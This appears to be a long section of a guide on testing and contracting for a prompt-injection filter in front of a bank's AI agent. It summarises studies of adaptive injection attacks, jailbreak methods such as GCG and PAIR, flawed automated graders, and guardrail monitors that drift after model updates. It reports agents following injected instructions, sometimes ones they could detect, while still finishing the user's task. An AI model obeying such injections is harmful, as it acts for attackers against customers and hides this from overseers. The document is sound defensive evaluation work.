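Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, and repeated the adaptive test with it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked and carried on with its task. The tasks, checkers and search method stayed the same.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
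|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Success within 64 attempts, goals that change data or take an action | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Legitimate tasks completed when there is no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but it reduced successful attacks on the first attempt by only about two-thirds, from 41 to 14. Against an attacker with 64 attempts, it saved fewer than one task in ten.

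The detector slowed the attacker down. Without it, the search had broken 79% of the tasks after eight attempts. With it, the search had broken 70% after 16 attempts and 84% after 64, so reaching 79% took between two and eight times as many attempts. That delay could matter much more to a bank that notices and blocks persistent senders than to one that doesn't.

Of the 862 attacks that beat the protected agent, 848 got past the detector. In the other 14, the detector blocked the page but the attacker still achieved the goal, in some cases because the goal was to disrupt the user's task. The bank should also check whether blocking can help an attacker. A fraudster who wants to delay a customer's complaint may only need to get the customer's email blocked.

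Successful attacks can also be hard to notice. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks on the protected agent that changed data or took an action, the agent also completed the user's task. A checker that treated a correct reply as evidence of safety would have missed nearly all of them.

#### False alarms

In this test, the detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages. At that rate it would hold up almost 14,000 of the bank's messages a day, against a limit of 200. On the full set of test pages, its false-alarm rate was 1.35% for raw HTML and 7.40% for Markdown, a plain-text format. If the bank's software converts attachments to plain text before the filter reads them, a supplier's HTML score is the wrong one to use.

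A stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate on Markdown to 0.88%, still nearly nine times the bank's limit. The rate in the adaptive test suggests the test used the looser threshold, so a setting that met the bank's limit would presumably have stopped fewer attacks.

General-purpose models used as detectors mostly did worse. Among them, GPT-6 Astra had the best balance of precision and recall, but it flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. GPT-5.5 flagged 19% to 21%, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% to 5%.

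#### Following an injection that the model can detect

Fifteen of the models took two separate tests on the same pages, one in which they had to say whether the page contained an injection and one in which they had to carry out the user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model flagged it in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra.

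A supplier therefore can't show that an agent is safe by showing that its model recognises injections. The finding also supports using a separate detector, since the same model may catch an attack when detection is its only task.

#### How far to trust the results

Nearly all the researchers list an affiliation with Perplexity, an AI search company with its own browser agent, and they tested their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. This makes their adaptive results more credible, because those results count against the detector. Their favourable comparison with other companies' models deserves more caution, since they trained BrowseSafe-Guard on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark.

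Their method of collecting injections also makes detection look easier than it is. They started from pages that an existing classifier had flagged or that contained suspicious phrases. Then they kept only those that three leading models judged to contain an injection, by at least four votes out of six. An injection subtle enough to escape these checks would not have entered the benchmark.

A filter that also checks actions may do better. In July 2026, Anthropic reported testing Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios without safeguards, and in one scenario when a detector checked incoming text and a classifier checked proposed actions. The scenarios used prewritten attacks, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who studies those safeguards and revises the attacks.

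### How success grows with attempts

If every attempt at a goal has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The formula is handy for rough planning, but real results can fall well below it or well above it.

*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two rates would be about 38% and 99%.

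This is probably because some goals are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the rest. The average success rate would then be 4.7% with one attempt, 34.1% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, almost exactly the reported figures. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that the remaining goals were out of reach. But any spread in difficulty makes the success rate rise more slowly than the formula predicts, because extra attempts at a goal the attacker has already achieved add nothing.

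Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to coding tests with Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack program. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 describes a different test, in which Gray Swan took attacks from its public contests that had worked on several models and tried them on Opus 4.5 without revising them in response. The card separately reports that Shade, in coding tasks where the model reasoned at length, succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. The 63% therefore comes from a large replay test, and Anthropic expects that attackers who had time to revise their attacks would do better.

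An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. The original injections succeeded on 4.00% of tasks against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the formula would predict about 28% within eight attempts. Chen and colleagues' search reached 79%. Against Kimi K2, the formula would predict 32% within 64 attempts, and the search reached 95%.

The bank therefore can't extrapolate the result at 50 attempts from the result at one or ten, so it has to run all 50.

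Newer models have much lower curves on Gray Swan's current benchmark for prompt injection, which again replays attacks from contests. These are the results in Anthropic's September 2026 card:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Formula's prediction for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | about 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | about 5.8% |
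| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | about 8.6% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

A curve also depends on the set of attacks used to measure it. In July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 2.0% at 15 attempts on an earlier version of the same benchmark, with 28 scenarios instead of 37 and 1,130 attacks instead of 1,804. Anthropic also tested the model with different safeguards in September, so the rise to 4.8% doesn't mean that Opus 5 got worse. The bank can't compare two suppliers' curves if they come from different versions of a benchmark.

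### Attempts, computation and money

The simplest way to report a filter's strength is the share of goals an attacker reaches within *k* attempts. This matches the bank's requirement, and two suppliers' results are comparable if the goals, the attacker and *k* are the same. This measure counts a goal reached on the second attempt the same as one reached on the forty-ninth, so the bank should also record the attempt number of every success and plot the share of goals reached against the number of attempts.

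The share of *attempts* that succeed is a poor substitute for the share of scenarios broken. Gray Swan ran a newer, stronger version of Shade against Claude Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker broke all 40 scenarios with or without Anthropic's prompt-injection detectors, even though the detectors cut the share of successful attempts from 90.93% to 18.21%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that as an 80% reduction.

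The number of attempts to the first success measures how much work a filter creates for an attacker, but an average is hard to interpret when attackers never achieve some goals. Chen and colleagues counted each unbroken task as 64 attempts, and the detector raised the resulting average from 9.73 to 16.98. Their figures imply that the average among broken tasks rose only from about 6 to about 8. Most of the increase came from unbroken tasks, so its size depends on the number assigned to them. If that number had been 200, the averages would have been about 18 and 38. The bank can avoid this problem by reporting the median over all goals, or "more than 50" if attackers achieve fewer than half.

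Attempts also vary in how much computation they need. One may be a template that takes a second to fill in, while another takes hours to compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the calculations that an attack needs. As a standard approximation, a language model performs about two calculations per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion calculations for 1,000 tokens. The researchers add up the calculations performed by the target model, any model that writes attacks, and the model that judges the answers. They then plot the success rate against the running total to find how much computation it takes to reach a 50% success rate.

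They tried three attack methods on ten open models, with up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. The table shows how many trillions of calculations it took to reach a 50% success rate against the smallest and largest versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Attack | Smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) | Largest model (7 billion) | Success within ten attempts, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
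| GCG, which searches for a suffix token by token | 20.0 | 399.7 | 73% |
| PAIR, in which a model rewrites the prompt | 15.5 | 38.9 | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 94% |

The templates still nearly always worked on the larger model, and they needed less than three times as much computation as on the smaller one. An attacker would therefore choose them over GCG. A test that used only GCG would make the larger model look 20 times as hard to break. When a supplier reports how much computation an attack needed, the bank should ask whether another attack could have done the same job with less.

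Success rates alone would not have shown some of these differences. Against one model without safety training, all three methods succeeded on every request within ten attempts, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to reach a 50% success rate. A defence can also make one attack harder and another easier. Safety training slightly increased the computation needed to break a small Qwen3 model with templates, while GCG's success rate against it rose from 36% to 67%.

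Ehghaghi and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters and an automated judge, and they didn't tailor their attacks to any defence. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how a commercial filter would perform. Counting the computation an attack uses is most useful for comparing automated attacks fairly, because the count doesn't depend on the tester's hardware or current prices.

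A fraudster who writes to a bank is rarely short of computation. He is more often limited by accounts, time, and how many messages he can send unnoticed. The bank should record the attempts, money and hours of human work spent on each goal. If it reports a price per success, as FAR.AI does for jailbreaks, it should divide the total spending by the number of goals the attacker achieved, because leaving out spending on failed goals would make the filter look cheaper to beat than it was.

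### Combining programs and people

A program can easily make 50 attempts at each of 40 goals, then repeat the test on the next supplier's filter. People are better at noticing that the agent trusts a particular form or misreads a particular date. Nasr and colleagues found that one very good human attacker roughly matched their automated search and that a crowd of people beat it, so relying on the program alone would be a mistake.

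Writing 2,000 attempts by hand at five minutes each would take one person about four working weeks. If the bank can't spare that time, people can work on only the most harmful goals and a random selection of the others. The bank can then use their results to reject the filter but not to accept it, because the sample is too small. If they attack 15 goals and break none, the 95% upper bound on the share of goals they could break is still about 18%.

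The bank also has to decide in advance how to count attempts by different attackers. If a program makes 50 attempts at a goal and a person makes another 50, that makes 100, which is more than the requirement allows. The simplest solution is to apply the 10% limit to each attacker's results separately. The bank can still report every break to the supplier, whoever found it.

It helps to let human testers try some goals before they see the program's attempts, since otherwise they tend to just refine those attempts. The attempts that nearly succeeded then give testers a good starting point, and the program can use the testers' ideas too. Shade similarly combines automated search with human insight.

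### When the grader is wrong

Adaptive tests are unusually sensitive to errors by automated judges because the judge scores up to 50 attempts per goal. The judges that Timm and colleagues checked wrongly marked 2.3% of failed attacks as successful. If such errors were independent, a judge with that error rate would mark at least one of 50 failed attempts as successful about 69% of the time. A filter that stopped every attack on 40 goals would then appear to have failed on about 27 of them.

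A false success also ends the search early. If a person rejects it, the bank should resume the search with the remaining attempts so that the goal doesn't get fewer attempts than the others.

The bank can avoid most of these errors by checking its own records, as the requirement specifies. Its mail records, for example, show whether a statement was sent. For misleading advice and similar harms, it will still need a judge, and it should prefer one that reports some false successes to one that misses real ones. Anthropic chose such a grader for its browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5. The grader sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened but missed almost none, so its errors made the model look worse than it was. People can correct such errors by reading every reported success.

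*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) took a similar precaution in testing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, with hundreds of thousands of attempts. Every apparent success went through a second, independent round of judging. That removes false successes but can't recover real ones that the first judge missed.

To find missed successes, people have to read some of the attempts marked as failures. A random sample helps, but it can leave many undetected. If they read 100 and find no mistakes, up to 3% of all those marked as failures could still be successes, or 60 out of 2,000. For each unbroken goal, they should also read the attempt that fulfilled the most parts of it, because it is the most likely to be a missed success. If the agent crashed or timed out, the attempt counts as neither a success nor a failure, and the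 bank should run it again.

Judges also need a precise definition of success. When Chen and colleagues measured how often models followed injections, their judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, even a change of tone. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 5 followed an injection that it could also detect on 19.74% of pages. In the adaptive test, where the attacker had to achieve the whole goal, the original injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks. The two tests differed in other ways, but the looser definition probably explains much of the gap.

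### The bank's result

Suppose the bank runs the test on 40 goals and the attacker succeeds on none of them. The 95% upper bound, calculated the same way as for new attacks, is 7.2%, so the filter meets the 10% limit. If the attacker succeeds on one goal, the observed rate is only 2.5%, but the upper bound is 11.3% and the filter fails.

Requiring no breaks in 40 goals is a harsh test for a good filter. One that would lose 5% of goals in the long run, half the bank's limit, has only a 13% chance of passing. The bank can allow one break if it tests 46 goals and two if it tests 61. With 61 goals, the same filter's chance of passing rises to 41%, and a filter that would lose 2% of goals passes 88% of the time instead of 45%. The bank has to choose the number of goals before the test starts, because adding goals after seeing a break gives the filter a second chance that the calculation doesn't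 account for.

The bound also assumes that the goals are independent trials. An attacker who discovers a trick on the third goal will use it on the other 37, so one weakness can look like many. Likewise, a filter without that weakness may do well on all 40. The bank should report which trick broke each goal and treat the 7.2% as approximate.

Above all, the figure applies only to these attackers, with this feedback and 50 attempts at each goal. Gray Swan's two versions of Shade show how much the attacker can matter. The older version broke 27 of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 5 without the detectors, and 31 against Claude Fable 5.1. The newer version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, broke 40 and 38, reversing the order of the two models. Gray Swan had trained both versions on the test scenarios, an advantage that a fraudster wouldn't have. Even so,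 both tests used the same models and 200 attempts per scenario, and only the attacker had improved.

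## Deciding, contracting and testing again

Suppose the bank has finished testing the filter and has these illustrative results.

| Test | Result | 95% upper bound | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks | Filter blocked 100 of 100 | – | Entry check only | Pass |
| Harmless messages | Filter flagged 1 of 6,000 | about 0.08% | 0.1% | Pass |
| Independent new attacks | 3 of 200 succeeded | about 4% | 5% | Pass |
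| Adaptive attacks, 50 attempts per goal | Attacker reached 14 of 40 goals | about 49% | 10% | Fail |

The filter passes three tests and fails one, but the bank shouldn't decide by counting passes. The replay result is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, and the adaptive result misses its limit by a wide margin. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for that miss, because a filter that lost exactly 10% of goals in the long run would lose 14 or more out of 40 only about once in 50,000 tests.

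The good result on new attacks is consistent with the bad one. If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would reach about 53% of goals, so it is unsurprising that attacks reached 35%.

The bank also needs to know which goals the attacker reached. For example, the attacker might have put an advertisement or a misleading sentence into a reply in nine of the 14 cases, opened a false dispute in three, and sent a customer's statement to a stranger in two. With the filter off, a new search reached 31 of the 40 goals.

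### Reject, restrict or return

The requirement supports rejecting the filter, which is the right choice if another product did much better in the same test or if the agent needs powers that the bank can't restrict. But the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked did no better, so the next candidate may well fail too. Launching the agent without a filter would be worse than keeping this one or trying another, because the attacker reached more than twice as many goals without it.

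The bank could instead accept the filter as a screen against casual attackers and limit what the agent may do. The false alarms are manageable, at about 33 a day, and nearly all single attempts failed. Most of the attackers in the Talos logs relied on simple pretexts, which the filter may well stop. Because of the two leaked statements, the bank still cannot accept the filter until it has closed that route by other means. The bank would also be waiving its adaptive limit, so nobody should later describe the filter as having passed. The bank should record the waiver as Liang proposes and set a date for it to lapse.

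Returning the filter to the supplier makes the most sense if a few tricks account for most of the failures. If 11 of the 14 successful attacks presented the attacker's goal as company policy, the supplier has a specific weakness to work on. If the attacker used 14 unrelated tricks, one more round of training is unlikely to bring the failure rate from 35% to below 10%.

The bank's best course is probably to restrict the agent and send the failures back at the same time, provided the agent is still useful when it can't send statements freely. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the risk left after such precautions, it may not be a good use for a language model.

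### Retesting after a fix

Suppose the supplier receives the 14 successful attacks and returns a filter that blocks all of them. If the bank sends only those attacks again, it has run a replay test, which the supplier could pass by writing 14 narrow rules. An attacker who found 14 ways through would search for others.

The bank therefore needs a fresh search, with new goals and starting attacks the supplier hasn't seen, including some from the reserved attack families. It should add the old 14 to the replay list. It should also repeat the false-alarm test on fresh messages, because the supplier may have fixed the failures by blocking more messages overall.

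Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a retest of this kind. Auto mode automatically checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again with a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

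The revised check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement is real, but much smaller than replaying the shared attacks alone might have suggested.

Each retest also gives a poor filter another chance to pass by luck. A filter whose true rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing one properly designed test, but up to about a 19% chance of passing at least one of four. The bank should agree on a maximum number of retests, perhaps two, and keep the results of every one.

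### Limiting the harm from a miss

#### Permissions

ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European security standard for AI, requires operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. David C repeats a stricter rule from a discussion between two developers: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While the bank's agent reads a shop's invoice, it should have no more access to customer records than the shop has. The agent could extract the amount and date, then pass them to a separate process that looks up the payment.

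#### Human approval

Having staff approve consequential actions is less safe than it sounds, because people who approve many requests get careless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. To measure it, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

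Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a bank employee would. The decline over a session is still a reason not to ask staff to approve hundreds of routine actions. In ordinary use, Claude Code users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude proposed. People may therefore pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions.

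The bank might require staff approval only when the agent tries to open a dispute above $500. The approval screen should take the recipient, account and amount from the bank's own systems, because an attacker who has misled the agent can also influence the agent's summary of the request. ETSI requires organisations that rely on human oversight to verify the measures that support it. The bank can do this by mixing invented malicious requests with the real requests that staff review. If staff reject 45 of 60 invented requests, approval stops roughly three-quarters of such attacks.

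#### Rate limits and logs

Suppose that once the filter has flagged five of a customer's messages, the bank sends all of that customer's messages to staff for a week. This gives an attacker with one account fewer chances to revise an attack. The bank can't work out the effect by counting only the goals reached within five attempts in the earlier results, because messages that pass the filter but don't achieve the attacker's goal don't count towards the five, and the attacker may open more accounts.

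Logs help the bank notice an attack and find out what happened. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. He also recommends responding to failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. If the mail system refuses the agent's request to send a statement to an unknown address, the refusal should trigger an immediate alert, because the agent has no legitimate reason to make that request.

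#### Which measures need testing with the filter

| Measure | Effect on the adaptive result | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Put some goals out of reach | Whether the attacker finds another route to the same harm |
| Human approval | Stops the share of harmful actions that staff reject | Staff decisions under a normal workload |
| Rate limits | Reduce the attempts available to each account | Attacks from one account and from several |
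| Logging | None, unless an alert leads someone to stop the attack in time | How long staff take to respond |

The bank should repeat the adaptive test with both the filter and these measures on. Subtracting the two leaked statements and three false disputes from the 14 reached goals would leave nine, or 22.5%, but the attacker might now get the agent to paste the same transactions into an ordinary reply. The bank should also run the test with the measures on and the filter off. If the attacker reaches ten goals without the filter and nine with it, the bank is paying a lot for very little extra protection.

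### When the model underneath changes

A pass applies only to one version of the filter, at one threshold, in front of one agent. Suppliers often change their products after the sale. OpenAI, for example, says in the documentation for its moderation service that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that customers may need to recalibrate any rules they built on its scores.

A customer can detect an unannounced change by sending the same texts regularly. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent Wikipedia text on 421 topics to OpenAI's moderation service and to models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more text about Israel. The study covers social topics, not prompt injection.

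In November 2026, Shire and Kim reported in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* how a model update can affect a guardrail's threshold. Their guardrail was a probe that reads a language model's internal activations. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two of the updates were tested on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

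| Updates | Comparisons | False alarms at least doubled | False alarms fell by half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from a raw model to its instruction-following version | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Mostly between instruction-following versions | 9 | 2 | 1 |

In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 30,000 wrongly flagged messages a day at the bank. In another case, false alarms almost disappeared, but detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. That failure is more dangerous for a bank, because customers would have fewer reasons to complain and staff might welcome the drop in alerts.

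The probe's AUC, which measures how well it ranks attacks above harmless texts, never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but many harmless messages cross the threshold. So a supplier that checks only the ranking after an update could honestly report that nothing is wrong.

Shire and Kim then set a new threshold by scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within about 2% of its target. The new threshold didn't always restore detection. In the comparison with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% at the new threshold afterwards.

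This remedy depends on the stored prompts being harmless. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The bank should therefore keep its stored messages where outsiders can't add to them.

These figures come from fairly small models, and the two groups of updates differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts. The bank's filter probably reads text instead of the agent's activations, so a new agent model wouldn't change its scores, though a new model inside the filter could. The attack results need checking in either case, because a new agent may obey instructions that the old one ignored.

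Some updates seem riskier than others. Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes on two open models after several kinds of update. Storing a model's numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Further training on new examples did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information, which matter to a bank, were the most fragile of the four kinds tested. A threshold can stop working even when the AUC is stable, so the bank should check false alarms even after the apparently safer change in precision.

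### What Sangfor's updates gained and lost

Updates can break a filter, but if the bank forbids them, it would give up protection against new threats. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes a guardrail sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company, which put the original version into service on March 30. Between April and June, Sangfor found new threats getting past it in live traffic, and the study follows six of them.

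For each threat, staff confirmed the failure and collected at least 30 examples. Language models then wrote about 4,000 harmful and harmless texts, and the system kept those that were hard for the current filter and some easier ones. It retrained the filter on these and the texts kept from earlier rounds. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The company's manual method took 40 to 90 hours.

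The table gives F1, the average of precision and detection, in percent.

| Threat, in order of update | Original filter | After the update for this threat | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
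| Requests written as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The gains are large and the losses on older threats are small. The final update, for example, lowered F1 by 0.8 points on gambling and 0.6 on role-play. But small changes in F1 can correspond to larger changes in the number of missed attacks. Ming and colleagues also tested each version on 500 classical Chinese attacks reproduced from published research. Their scores imply that the original filter missed 201 of these and that the first update cut this to 57. After the next five updates, none aimed at classical Chinese, the filter missed 77, 26, 51, 65 and about 56.

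Sangfor's rule for automatic release allows F1 on an older threat to fall by up to five points from the previous version. On a test set containing only attacks, a fall from 97 to 92 raises the share of missed attacks from about 6% to 15%. Smaller falls over several updates could also add up without breaking the rule. The bank should compare each update with both the version it accepted and the previous one.

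Sangfor has an interest in these results, since two of the eight authors work there and the lead author did the work as an intern. The team built the six main test sets around traffic the deployed filter had misclassified, which probably made the original version look worse than it was on ordinary traffic. The final version also scored 92 to 97 on three sets of attacks reproduced from other researchers' work, so the gains aren't confined to Sangfor's own data. These results don't show how the updated filter would perform against an attacker who revised attacks against it.

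The company reports that its system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The system failed twice to fix the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and passed it to staff. A bank whose customers write in less common languages should ask who handles such cases and how quickly.

### Contract terms

The contract should let updates through but give the bank time to check them. A customer who accepted Sangfor's March filter and then refused every update would have stayed exposed to six known threats. Accepting every update without testing would have left the customer with an acceptance result for a product it no longer used. The periods below are illustrative.

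| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Version and threshold | The contract names the filter version, the model inside it and the threshold. The bank controls the threshold. |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 14 days' notice and a test copy. For an emergency fix, it gives notice the same day and keeps the previous version available for 30 days. |
| Retests | The supplier permits the tests in the agreed schedule and doesn't train on fresh test attacks until the bank has decided. |
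| Bypasses | The supplier reports any confirmed bypass within three days, including those other customers find. |
| Time to fix | The supplier has five working days to fix a bypass that reaches a critical goal and 30 days for others. Fresh attacks must confirm the fix. |
| Right to leave | The bank may leave without penalty after two failed retests or a missed deadline for a critical fix. The service continues for 90 days while the bank moves. |

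Sangfor's update times suggest that five working days is realistic for a supplier that trains its own filter. A supplier that resells someone else's model may need longer. If so, the contract should require a temporary measure, such as sending the affected type of document to staff.

ETSI's standard requires developers to tell operators about security threats they can't resolve and to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Developers should also keep a log of changes to prompts and other settings that affect how the system works. The standard allows them to share that log with operators but doesn't require it, so a bank that wants to see the log should require access in the contract.

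Banks in the European Union must also follow Article 30 of DORA, the law on digital resilience in finance, which lists terms that their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), these include termination rights, notice periods, and help with incidents at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. The Dutch financial regulator, AFM, adds that an exit strategy has to allow for a decline in the quality of the service. For a guardrail, the bank can define that decline in measurable terms as failed retests.

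### When to test again

ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. According to *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, organisations should treat major updates as significant system changes and reassess their security. Running every test after every small change would cost too much, so the bank needs a schedule that reserves expensive tests for changes likely to affect those tests' results.

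| Trigger | Tests |
|---|---|
| Any change to the filter, threshold, agent or document conversion, and weekly without one | Agreed harmless phrase, replay list and stored harmless messages |
| A new filter version or underlying model, a new language or document type, or a failed weekly check | Fresh false-alarm test and at least 200 new attacks |
| A new agent model, a new tool or permission, a major filter update, or a bypass that reaches a critical goal | Fresh adaptive test, with the other safeguards switched on |
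| Twelve months since the last full test | All of the above |

The replay list should include every attack that has ever got through, and the bank should compare results attack by attack. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes how an antivirus update can let through malicious programs that the previous version caught. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns of a similar problem in guardrails, where training on a new threat can weaken detection of existing ones. If a filter catches 196 of 200 attacks both before and after an update, the total stays the same even if the filter now misses four attacks it used to catch and catches the four it used to miss. A newly missed attack on a critical goal should delay the update, whatever the total.

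The weekly run can also reveal changes the supplier didn't announce. The bank stores the filter's exact scores for a few hundred fixed texts and compares each week's scores with them. A hosted filter's scores may vary slightly from run to run, so the bank should measure that variation during acceptance. If many scores later move by more than that, the bank should ask the supplier what changed and run the same tests it would run on a new version.

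The bank can keep using the version it accepted until it finishes a retest. If the supplier has already replaced that version, the agent should go back to drafting replies for staff to send, and should not be able to open disputes or send documents itself.
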